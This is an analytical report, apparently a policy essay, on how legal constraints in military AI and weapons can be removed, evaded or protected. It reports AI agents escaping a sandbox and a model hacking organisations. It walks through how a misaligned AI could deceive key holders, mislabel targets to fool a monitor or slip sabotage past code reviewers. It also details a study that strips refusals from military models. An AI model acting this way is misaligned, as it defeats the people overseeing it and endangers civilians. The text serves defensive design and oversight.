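The published terms do not settle what happens when the model refuses a lawful request. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, while OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety software. If a filter blocked an officer planning a lawful strike on an ammunition depot, each side could cite its own clause. The two might resolve the dispute by agreement, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Pentagon also wanted technical safeguards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. If they did not, the Pentagon could use the ruling against Anthropic as a threat, because a filter changes what a product will do much as training does. OpenAI could therefore lose the contract for using the technical control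 it has over its safeguards.

### Whether armies get models that refuse less

The evidence that Claude refuses some government users' prompts comes from a civilian agency. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The District Court attributes the refusals to the agency's use of that version instead of a tailored Claude Gov model. This implies that Claude Gov refuses less, though the court gives no refusal rates.

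OpenAI says that it does not give the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off" or without safety training. It accuses other AI companies of reducing their safeguards for national security customers and relying mainly on usage policies. OpenAI had an interest in this comparison because it was explaining why it had won a contract that a rival had lost. But its description of other companies fits what the court found about Claude Gov.

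In September Vincent reported that the Pentagon was starting to use "military-tuned frontier AI models". A company that builds such models found that tuning a model for military work does not necessarily make it refuse fewer requests.

### How often models refuse soldiers' questions

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the company EdgeRunner AI tested 31 public AI models and three military ones for refusals. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions that troops might realistically ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers counted a refusal when a model declined on grounds of safety or policy, and recorded vague or evasive answers separately.

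| Public model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |

The researchers argue that such refusals endanger troops, because military action is inherently violent and soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. They may also need answers quickly. A sergeant who asks how insurgents hide roadside bombs is probably trying to find one, but a model that judges the question by its subject will refuse the sergeant as well as a bomber.

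The argument is sound, but the percentages overstate how often models refuse soldiers' everyday requests, because the veterans deliberately wrote questions that models were likely to refuse. GPT 5.2's 95 percent refusal rate applies only to those questions. EdgeRunner also sells military models, so it benefits if buyers find the public ones unsuitable. The researchers tested public models, and the Pentagon may receive different versions.

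The two Claude models answered about ten times as many of the questions as GPT 5.2, although the Pentagon shut out Anthropic over its restrictions and signed with OpenAI. A company's red lines are a poor guide to how often its models refuse. The companies' disputes with the Pentagon were about contracts and control. Trained refusals are a separate matter, and soldiers may notice them more.

In the same tests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank response to 12.8 percent of the questions, which the researchers attribute to filters running outside the model. They presume that a supplier could remove these filters fairly easily for a military customer, whereas refusals are part of the model itself.

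### Whether refusals survive retraining

Retraining a model for another purpose can leave its refusals almost unchanged. EdgeRunner had retrained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, to teach it about military work. The original refused 97.0 percent of the veterans' questions, and the military version refused 96.7 percent.

The safeguards did not withstand a deliberate attempt to remove them. FitzGerald and colleagues altered the military model to suppress its refusals and compared many versions, from barely to heavily changed. They also measured each version's performance on other military tasks, such as questions about combat medicine and logistics, and on general tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. The table shows four of these versions. Its third column gives the share of a separate set of harmful, non-military requests that each version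 still refused.

| Version of the model | Military questions answered | Harmful non-military requests refused | Average change on other military tasks | Average change on general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely changed | 3.3% | 95% | −0.3% | +0.1% |
| Moderately changed | 69.5% | 57% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| Heavily changed | 93.1% | 10% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| Most heavily changed | 82.7% | 4% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

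The moderate change raised the number of questions the model answered from about 7 of the 221 to about 154, and it hardly damaged the model's other abilities. Removing most of the remaining refusals did much more damage. The heavily changed version made more mistakes in its reasoning, and with the heaviest change the model even answered fewer of the veterans' questions. The damage also varied by subject, with one version losing 16.2 percent on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft and nothing measurable on one of the combat medicine tests.

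Google's open model Gemma 3 12B showed a similar pattern. An altered version that someone had already published answered 95.5 percent of the veterans' questions, up from 41.8 percent for the original, but did 12.3 percent worse on average on the general tests.

The results come from one company and two models, and the researchers kept most of their military tests private, although they offer to let US military personnel and civil servants audit them. The results agree with earlier research cited in the paper, in which retraining overwrote a model's safety training. A trained refusal therefore does little to stop an army that holds the weights, although removing it takes effort and lowers the model's quality. An army unwilling to accept those drawbacks could choose a model that refuses less to begin with. EdgeRunner's other military model, which it built from an open model by the French company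 Mistral, answered 63.7 percent of the questions without any such alteration.

FitzGerald and colleagues consider the loss of quality unacceptable for a model that has to answer nearly everything. They recommend training military models without ever teaching them these refusals. They would keep other safety behaviours, such as those against unlawful impersonation and revealing personal information, and remove only those that prevent troops from carrying out a mission.

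As the altered model answered more of the soldiers' legitimate questions, it also refused fewer harmful requests unrelated to military work. This shows why it is difficult to remove only some refusals afterwards and keep the rest. The veterans' questions were all legitimate, so the study did not measure whether the model would still refuse an unlawful order. An army that removes refusals so that its sergeants can ask about roadside bombs could find that the model would also write the minister's false report about the hospital.

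## When the controller is a misaligned AI

A minister who has a model write a false report about a hospital still has to want the hospital bombed, but a misaligned AI might write the same report unprompted. If such an AI controlled a weapon or its software, the legal constraint would have to withstand the system it was meant to restrain.

The argument that the constraint would fail has four steps:

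1. An AI system directs weapons or maintains their software.
2. It has aims that the constraint blocks.
3. It has the access needed to get around the constraint, or can obtain it.
4. Nobody notices and stops it in time.

All four steps have to be true of the same system. If each had a 50 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 6 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be about 66 percent. Nobody has reliable figures for any of the steps, but some are much more doubtful than others.

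### AI in command and AI in the workshop

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) points out that US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven system in Operation Epic Fury. But a model that advises people does not control a weapon. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) cites New York Times reporting of evidence that a self-directed Russian drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Such a drone is closer to an AI controlling a weapon, but software can pick out targets without being able to plan, and a system that cannot plan will not plot to change its own rules.

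An AI system that maintains weapons software is a nearer prospect. The Department of War instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September, encourages the armed forces to use AI to automate software development. The military analyst Paul Scharre told Rodriguez in an interview that he expected AI to be adopted fastest in cyberwarfare, since that kind of warfare takes place on computers. He also put AI's share of the US defence budget at only about 1 percent.

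### Whether an AI would have such aims

The second step is the most disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several arguments for it. In one of them, Dung argues that developers will build misaligned AI because aligning an advanced system is extremely difficult, and that such an AI would then try to disempower humanity because power is useful for reaching a wide range of goals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) applies a similar idea to weapons, warning that a sufficiently advanced AI might treat any control mechanism as an obstacle and get around it.

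*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* objects that the classic argument depends heavily on the AI being able to take over the world very easily and in many ways. A weaker AI would have to weigh the possible gain against the risk of failure. For example, an AI that maintained a fleet of drones might do better to leave their legal rules alone if inspectors were likely to find an edit and could then cut off its access to the drones. Many misaligned aims would also not conflict with the law of war. An AI that wanted more computing power would gain little by bombing a hospital.

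The conflict could also come from the AI's training objective rather than a desire for power. Developers might train an AI to raise the share of missions that succeed. If a rule protecting hospitals makes some missions fail, the AI would score better by loosening it. Israeli officers reportedly lowered a threshold for a similar reason when they were short of targets.

Anthropic's Claude hacked into at least three organisations during a security experiment, according to *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*. The experiment involved no weapons, and a model can exceed its authority without having a settled aim of its own. But legal constraints also limit what a system may do, so an army should not let a model that exceeds its authority, for whatever reason, maintain them.

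### How an AI compares with a hostile government

A government that controls its own software can use all five routes around a constraint. A misaligned AI starts with fewer powers but has some advantages a government lacks.

| What removal may require | Hostile government | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Can order the change | Has none, but may draft orders that officials sign |
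| Physical access | Sends technicians | Needs people or robots to act for it |
| Signing keys | Can pressure or replace the holders | Has to steal the keys or persuade the holders |
| Programming | Needs willing engineers | Can write the code itself |
| Speed | Depends on staff and procedures | Fast on computers, but no faster where people load software by hand |
| Secrecy | Depends on everyone involved keeping quiet | May need no accomplices, but can leave records on the computers it uses |

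A government that needs 20 engineers to write the code runs a considerable risk that one of them will talk. An AI that writes the code itself avoids this risk. The AI's speed is less useful if technicians have to install the software by hand at dozens of bases.

An AI without the signing keys could persuade the officials who hold them to approve a change. It might send them a false report of a camera fault and ask for a lower certainty threshold, and they could sign believing that they were correcting an error. If they refused, though, the AI could not dismiss them, whereas a president could. Splitting a key among several people therefore works better against an AI than against the government that appoints them, as long as they can check the camera without relying on the AI's report.

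Ordinary protection against tampering may not help much here. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires anti-tamper mechanisms suited to the consequences of interference by "unauthorized parties", but an AI that the army has assigned to update the software is an authorised party. To restrain it, designers have to limit what an authorised maintainer can change.

A hostile government can also make a misaligned AI more dangerous. War Room (2024), the US Army War College's online journal, notes that totalitarian regimes have an additional reason to want autonomous forces, because their own soldiers might turn against them. Replacing those soldiers also removes people who could refuse to carry out an AI's plan. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid worldwide nuclear war,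 and asks whether military AI could leave room for people to disobey.

### Whether anyone would notice in time

*It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* recounts a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test secretly set up a message board to share tips on cheating, then escaped a supposedly sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident did not involve weapons, but it shows that AI agents can obtain access nobody meant to give them and can secretly share information while people are testing them.

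The available evidence gives little reassurance that an army would watch its weapons more closely than a company watches a test. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor of federal agencies, of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their monitoring plans may improve.

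Detection could be even harder in wartime. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that wars other than those between great powers make armies more likely to deploy misaligned AI, to give it dangerous capabilities, and to do so where problems are hard to detect and fix. The paper presents these as hypotheses and acknowledges that they have less evidence behind them than its claims about escalation and terrorism.

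Weapons have some physical limits that help defenders. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that even on platforms carrying strategic weapons, physical controls and human overrides can reduce the harm. A drone also has to return for fuel and missiles, which people can withhold. An AI that tampers with a drone in the workshop has to hide the change until the drone is in the air, which gives inspectors time to find it.

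The second and fourth steps are therefore the most doubtful. The AI may have no reason to remove the constraint, and people may catch it if it tries. Designers can do the most about the third step, by denying the AI access to the constraint.

### A constraint that the model cannot update

A misaligned AI may not need to remove a constraint that is inside the controlling model, such as a trained refusal. The same training produces the model's aims and its refusals, so faulty training could make both unreliable. Tests might miss the fault for the same reason they can miss a hidden loyalty. A trained refusal can use everything the model knows about a request, but this advantage is useful only if the model applies its knowledge honestly.

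A separate device offers better protection. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) calls the idea of attaching a distinct piece of software or hardware to a machine to constrain it "very appealing". Engineers have a well-established way to do this, called Simplex, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies to machines run by AI. The AI normally controls the machine while a monitor checks that its operation remains safe. If it does not, the monitor switches to a much simpler controller that engineers have verified. This controller does not have to perform as well as the AI. In a drone, it might only have to hold fire and fly home.

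The monitor that enforces a weapon's legal constraints should run on its own chip and control the only path to the release mechanism. The AI could request permission to fire but could not alter the monitor's memory, and new rules would arrive as signed files through a port the AI cannot reach. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) goes further, proposing that a model's output never trigger force directly. Under either design, an AI that decided to bomb a hospital could not release the bomb by itself.

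A monitor has to be simple enough to verify, but much of the law of war is complex. A small program can check whether a point is within 500 metres of a listed hospital, but it cannot easily judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Designers could add a second AI model to make that judgment, but its aims might also be wrong.

Separation also does not stop the AI from giving the monitor false information. The monitor can enforce the hospital rule fairly independently if it has its own map and its own way of determining where the weapon is aimed. But to enforce a ban on firing at civilians, it has to distinguish them from combatants. If it relies on the AI for this, the AI can label everyone in view as a combatant and the monitor will permit the attack. The classification problem that Spiegel raised about Arkin's governor becomes harder when the classifier might mislabel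 people deliberately.

The monitor could have its own camera and recognition software and permit a shot only when both systems identify a combatant. This would make deception harder but would block more lawful shots. If each system independently fails to recognise 10 percent of lawful targets, together they block 19 percent. A commander who loses that many lawful shots will have a legitimate reason to ask for the second check to be removed.

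Even with accurate information, the monitor would not block harmful choices that break no rule. A misaligned AI could waste its missiles on worthless military targets or leave a town undefended.

### Human review of code written by AI

A separate monitor gives little protection if the AI wrote the monitor's software. The Department of War's September instruction partly addresses this by requiring at least human review and approval of AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. It treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and holds developers fully accountable for it. AI-written tests must go through checks similar to those for handwritten tests, so an AI could not simply write a bad change and an unchecked test that the change would pass.

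The instruction does not cover software funded as research or prototypes until the software moves into acquisition or operational use, and parts of the department can request exceptions. By the time the review rule applies, a prototype might already contain a lot of AI-written code that no person has read.

Review also takes time. A reviewer with 40 hours a week and 80 changes to check can spend half an hour on each. If AI raises the number of changes to 800 and nobody hires more reviewers, each gets three minutes. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, Pentagon guidance for software teams, cites research in which organisations that adopted AI coding quickly without matching oversight saw more duplicated code and declining quality. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that, in military AI generally, placing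 a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security.

What happens after a reviewer finds a harmful change matters too. Assume that a reviewer catches 90 percent of them and that a misaligned AI submits ten. If the reviewer corrects each one as an ordinary bug and lets the AI continue, the chance that at least one gets through is:

*1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.65, or 65 percent*

If the army suspends the AI as soon as a reviewer catches a sabotage attempt, the AI has to succeed on its first try, and its chance of success falls to 10 percent. But AI systems also introduce serious bugs by accident, and an army that stopped work after each one would lose much of the speed it wanted from AI. Reviewers would have to distinguish sabotage from error, often based on a few lines of code that could be either.

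Human review works best on a short program that rarely changes, because a person can read all of it and question each change. A monitor that only compares coordinates with a list of hospitals could be such a program, but the software that prepares the list probably could not, because it constantly has to process new maps and reports. If the army has not classed that software as security- or safety-critical, an AI could change how it handles hospitals without triggering the requirement for human approval.

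## Rules on changing a weapon's constraints, and ways to detect a change

International law mostly leaves governments to decide whether to change the legal constraints built into their own weapons, such as how a drone handles hospitals. No treaty forbids a state from removing such a constraint. The law of war does prohibit the unlawful attacks that might follow, and treaty law requires many states to review new weapons before using them.

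### When a software change needs a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires any member state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the treaty, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of its weapons. States do these reviews themselves and need not publish the results, so outsiders rarely learn which version of a weapon's software the reviewers saw.

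Article 36 does not mention software updates. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews interprets the duty to review as covering existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. This test is harder to apply to a changed software value than to a new warhead. Lowering a drone's minimum certainty from 0.9 to 0.7 leaves the hardware unchanged, but in the earlier example it multiplied the number of civilians mistaken for combatants by six. A lawyer who looks at the effect would call that a change of function, but a programme manager under time pressure might treat it as a change of settings.

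Lawyers cannot review everything an army loads into a drone, because mission rules and maps change too often. They could instead approve a range of settings in advance and require a new review for anything outside it. The law does not list which changes need a new review, so the last column below is a judgement about what would be sensible.

| Change to the drone | Effect on protected people | Sensible treatment |
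|---|---|---|
| Adding a new hospital to the map | More protection | Load at once and check afterwards |
| Stricter rules of engagement for one mission | More protection | Commander's approval |
| Lower minimum certainty, inside the approved range | Less protection | Approval from above the commander, with a recorded reason |
| Lower minimum certainty, outside the approved range | Less protection | New legal review |
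| Wider definition of "combatant" | Less protection | New legal review |
| Marking the hospital rule inactive | Less protection | New legal review |
| Repair to the radio software | None intended | Tests to confirm that the drone's verdicts have not changed |

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an advance control directive, a document that could record such a range. She models it on the directives in which patients set out the treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Before deployment, people with the authority to command the weapon would watch it in simulations, slowed down or sped up to a pace a person can follow, and then agree on its permitted actions. After an incident, investigators could compare the weapon's conduct with the agreed terms.

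Devitt does not specify the legal requirements or operational limits that a directive would contain. A directive would still help to detect tampering, because settings outside the agreed terms would mean that someone had changed the drone or that it had malfunctioned. But the government that wrote the directive could replace it just before an attack.

A deeper gap in weapons review is that a weapon can be lawful without any built-in constraint. Military lawyers approve rifles even though a soldier can shoot a prisoner with one, because soldiers can also use them lawfully. By the same reasoning, they could approve a drone with no built-in rule protecting hospitals, if its crew can keep it away from them. Removing such a rule would undermine the approval only if the reviewers had relied on it, for instance because nobody supervises the drone in flight. A review should therefore state which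 constraints its approval depends on.

### Directive 3000.09 and the officials who apply it

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, which Devitt quotes, includes weapons that a supervising operator can override. Designers must make sure such a weapon lets its users apply "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate.

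Under the 2023 version, an autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service, although some defensive weapons are exempt. A new version of an approved weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those the officials approved. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

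Deleting a drone's rule protecting hospitals would presumably count as a substantial difference. It is less clear that lowering a certainty threshold would, and the people who decide work in the same department as the people who want the change. The directive is a reasonable defence against a programme manager or field commander who wants to loosen a rule quietly, but a much weaker one against a defence secretary, because everyone who conducts the review or can waive it works for him.

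The directive is also an order within the executive branch. Congress did not enact it, so the executive can change it without asking Congress.

### Whether the human judgment requirement survived January

Soon after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed that Hegseth's January memorandum on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. But in late June, *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, described the requirement and the reviews that enforce it as current policy.

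The later account is more likely to be right about the formal position. President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June, which would make little sense if the Pentagon had already dropped the directive's central requirement. OpenAI's Pentagon contract also cites the directive by its 2023 date. Human Rights Watch may still be right about practice, since officials under orders to adopt AI faster can accept less human judgment without amending the directive. In a January speech reported by KJZZ, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

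Trump's order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and requires a review every year after that. The press seems not to have reported a new version by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update quietly. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may never become public.

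The memorandum requires the update to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a line of authority for accomplishing "a lawful objective", so an official who wanted to keep a legal constraint could argue that a weapon may refuse an unlawful order under the new standard, even though refusing a commander's order might seem to violate it.

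That argument would have to succeed inside the government, because the memorandum expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States or its officials. It also rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued under it. A later president can do the same to any rule that exists only in such a document.

### A targeting doctrine that the public cannot read

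In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to fire at. The Pentagon did not release the unclassified document, but Bloomberg's reporters obtained access to it. According to The Straits Times, the doctrine states that a human currently initiates each action, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also states that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

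Those passages come from a chapter on the future and do not authorise anyone to field such weapons now. The doctrine still holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement, and warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. In June the Pentagon announced AI tools to give commanders targeting options faster, and said the tools would not select or strike targets on their own.

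Built-in constraints would become more important under the planned change, in which an AI system starts the attacks and a person monitors several drones at once. The hospital rule in a drone is a second check when a person starts each attack, but after the change it may be the only check that acts before the drone fires a missile. Loosening the rule would then do more harm, and the monitor would have less time to notice.

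The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that use AI but does not provide them. It suggests using AI to compare target data from several platforms, which could expose a false report if the platforms are independent. Some targeting experts hope for automated checks against public maps, with people reviewing any anomaly.

The Pentagon updated the doctrine in September 2024, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. Outsiders trying to judge whether a weapon's rules match official procedure would have to use that eight-year-old text.

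### The right to modify the software

Whoever maintains a weapon needs both the legal right and the technical ability to change its software. According to ExecutiveGov, the Department of War's September instruction on software requires contracts to give the department enough intellectual property and data rights to operate, maintain, modify and secure its software over the long term.

An army has good reason to want a contract right to change its weapons' software. The Netherlands depends on the United States for updates to its F-35s, and the Pentagon does not want to depend on a contractor in the same way. A contractor might go bankrupt, raise its prices or take months to fix a program that confuses ambulances with troop carriers. But the right to fix that error also lets the Pentagon delete the protection for ambulances.

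The June memorandum works against another possible check, which is to require a supplier to countersign changes to a weapon's legal rules. It tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify one, without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a sensible protection against a supplier that secretly loosens a constraint or builds in a hidden loyalty. However, a supplier whose signature was required could block an update the weapon needed by withholding it. The government could approve such an arrangement in the contract but would have little reason to.

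The White House directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring read the termination rule as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, which was the issue in the Anthropic dispute.

The September instruction at least requires a record of some changes. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* quotes a provision requiring software teams that use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test code. That record would help an investigator trace a bad change to the AI system that suggested it. It would help less if the team wanted the change, because the team keeps the record.

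### Shorter reviews for weapons against drones

Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons gives some idea of how the Pentagon handles repeat reviews. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which appears to reprint the official announcement. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

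The rule about material changes is sensible because an army gains nothing by testing an identical weapon twice. But whether the rule covered a change to a constraint layer would depend on how officials described the change. A drone with a lower certainty threshold is still the same model doing the same job, and the official filling in the form may not regard a single number as part of its configuration.

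The memorandum also makes refusing a request more work than granting it. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force, and must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon. If testing points to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues. These weapons mainly shoot at drones, and the troops they defend can die if approval is delayed, so the hurry is easier to justify than it would be for weapons that attack people. The memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law or change the rules for operational use. If the Pentagon extended the same procedure to the constraints in its own attack drones, a careless reviewer could approve a request with much less explanation than a cautious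 one would need to refuse it.

### What the congressional auditors found

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published its report on how well the Pentagon follows its guidelines for responsible AI. A Senate report on the defence bill for fiscal year 2025 prompted the review, so a legislature can make the executive account for itself even when the legislature has not written the rules. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes a survey of 10 parts of the department about 10 selected projects, some of which automatically identify targets.

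Most respondents had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. But four of the 10 said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and six had identified risks in using the projects in operations, KJZZ reported. The auditors chose 10 projects out of more than 300, so these results can't be generalized to all of the Pentagon's AI projects. The auditors also relied on what officials told them, and the survey did not test whether anyone had tampered with software.

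The department's wider plan for responsible AI was also behind. In April, 29 of its 64 planned efforts were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting out its members' duties or how often they should meet. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap.

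The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and address the lack of staff, but it had done neither by 22 October. Officials had already told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation.

The guidelines come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told the reporter that this meant the department had signalled that it should follow them, but that they did not have the force of a department instruction.

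### Proposals in the 2027 defence bill

Congress could write limits into a statute, usually the annual defence bill, and the Pentagon could not revise them by itself. In October, Allison McManus's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged Congress to use the 2027 bill to make the Pentagon protect safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops military AI.

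Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the bill would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. It resembles the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth wants to set up by October 2027. Only the Senate committee's version contained the provision in October. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether Congress would back the command in the bill.

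The authority to run tests matters most for constraints. A single command would know the weapons well and could find faults that scattered offices miss. But it would also want those weapons in service, and it would be testing changes its own officers had requested. A bill creating the command could leave the approval of looser constraints to an outside office.

### A log that shows when someone has edited it

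Any rule about who may change a constraint depends on someone detecting the change. The simplest tool is a tamper-evident log, a record that no one can alter without leaving a sign. It uses the same kind of short fingerprint that a weapon uses to check signed software. Each new entry's fingerprint is calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint, which links the entries in a hash chain.

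Suppose a drone records every day how far from a hospital it must stay before it may fire. A toy version of the fingerprint takes the previous fingerprint, multiplies it by 31, adds the distance in metres and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 1, so Monday's fingerprint is:

*31 × 1 + 500 = 531*

On Tuesday, a commander cuts the required distance from 500 metres to 100 for one strike. He restores it on Wednesday and later edits the log so that Tuesday's entry reads 500.

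| Day | True distance | True fingerprint | Distance in the edited log | Fingerprint in the edited log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 500 m | 531 | 500 m | 531 |
| Tuesday | 100 m | 561 | 500 m | 961 |
| Wednesday | 500 m | 891 | 500 m | 291 |

An inspector who wrote down 891 on Wednesday evening can recalculate the chain from the edited log, get 291 and know that someone has changed the log. She needs only the number she wrote down, even if she never saw Tuesday's original entry.

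The toy version is easy to cheat, because the commander could write 500 for Tuesday and 100 for Wednesday and the chain would still end in 891. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records that share one.

Even a perfect fingerprint function fails if nobody outside the commander's control keeps the fingerprints, because he can change an entry, recalculate the whole chain and hand over a log that correctly ends in 291. The drone therefore has to send its latest fingerprint regularly to someone he doesn't control. If it does so weekly, he can still rewrite anything recorded since the last deposit, up to seven days of entries.

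A government could deposit fingerprints abroad without revealing its rules if it added a long, secret random number to each entry before calculating the fingerprint. Nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint to the entry, but without the random number an enemy could calculate the fingerprint for every distance from 0 to 2,000 metres and look for a match.

The log also contains only what the software writes in it. A technician who makes the drone record a limit of 500 metres while it applies one of 100 metres produces an unbroken chain of false entries. Designers can make this harder by having the monitor that controls the weapon write the log from the same memory it uses to make its decision.

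Inspectors also need the full log, even if supervisors read a shorter one. Devitt suggests that an autonomous vehicle's logbook could compress long uneventful periods so that people pay attention to the changes, and gives the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel, as an example. This helps a tired supervisor, but if the compression software treats a settings change as uneventful, Tuesday's 100-metre setting would be missing from the version people read.

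### Gubrud and Altmann's proposal for a treaty

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann applied the same technique to arms control in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They wanted states to be able to show that a human had controlled each attack. A state would keep a record of each attack, including the data the operator saw and the actions they took, and would deposit only the record's fingerprint with an international body. If an attack later came under suspicion, investigators could ask for the record and check it against the fingerprint.

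Their proposal concerned human control, but a state could also include the constraint's rules as they stood when the weapon fired. Investigators looking into the strike near the hospital would then learn that the rules set the distance at 100 metres that Tuesday, without having to inspect the drone or learn the rules for any other day.

The fingerprint proves that nobody has altered the record since the deposit, but not that the record was true to begin with or that the state recorded every attack. A state could also refuse to hand over an embarrassing record, or claim that an enemy shell destroyed it. A treaty could treat a missing record as a violation, but that would sometimes punish an army that really had lost its records.

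### Inspections, and what happens after the inspectors leave

Inspectors from a court, a parliament or an international body could also read the software from each drone's memory, calculate its fingerprint and compare it with that of the approved version. They should use their own equipment to read the memory, because altered software can be programmed to report the approved fingerprint.

Inspectors need not check every weapon. If an army has altered 10 of its 200 drones and inspectors pick 20 at random, they have about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one altered drone. If the army has altered the whole fleet, they will find the change in the first drone they open. Random sampling is therefore good for detecting a policy of altering weapons across the fleet, but less reliable for detecting a small unit kept for special work, and it cannot detect altered drones in a hangar that the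 inspectors do not know about.

The main difficulty is that software can change in minutes. Inspectors who count missiles can expect most of them to still be there a month later. But a government could load the approved rules before a visit and restore its own version as soon as the inspectors left, so a fingerprint of the software taken during the visit would not show which version was in use the next day.

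Unannounced visits make an army more likely to be caught loosening a weapon's rules. If inspectors arrive on one randomly chosen day in each 30-day month, they have a 10 percent chance of catching a change that lasts three days and a 50 percent chance of catching one that lasts fifteen. This could deter a government that plans a long campaign, but it does little to deter a single strike.

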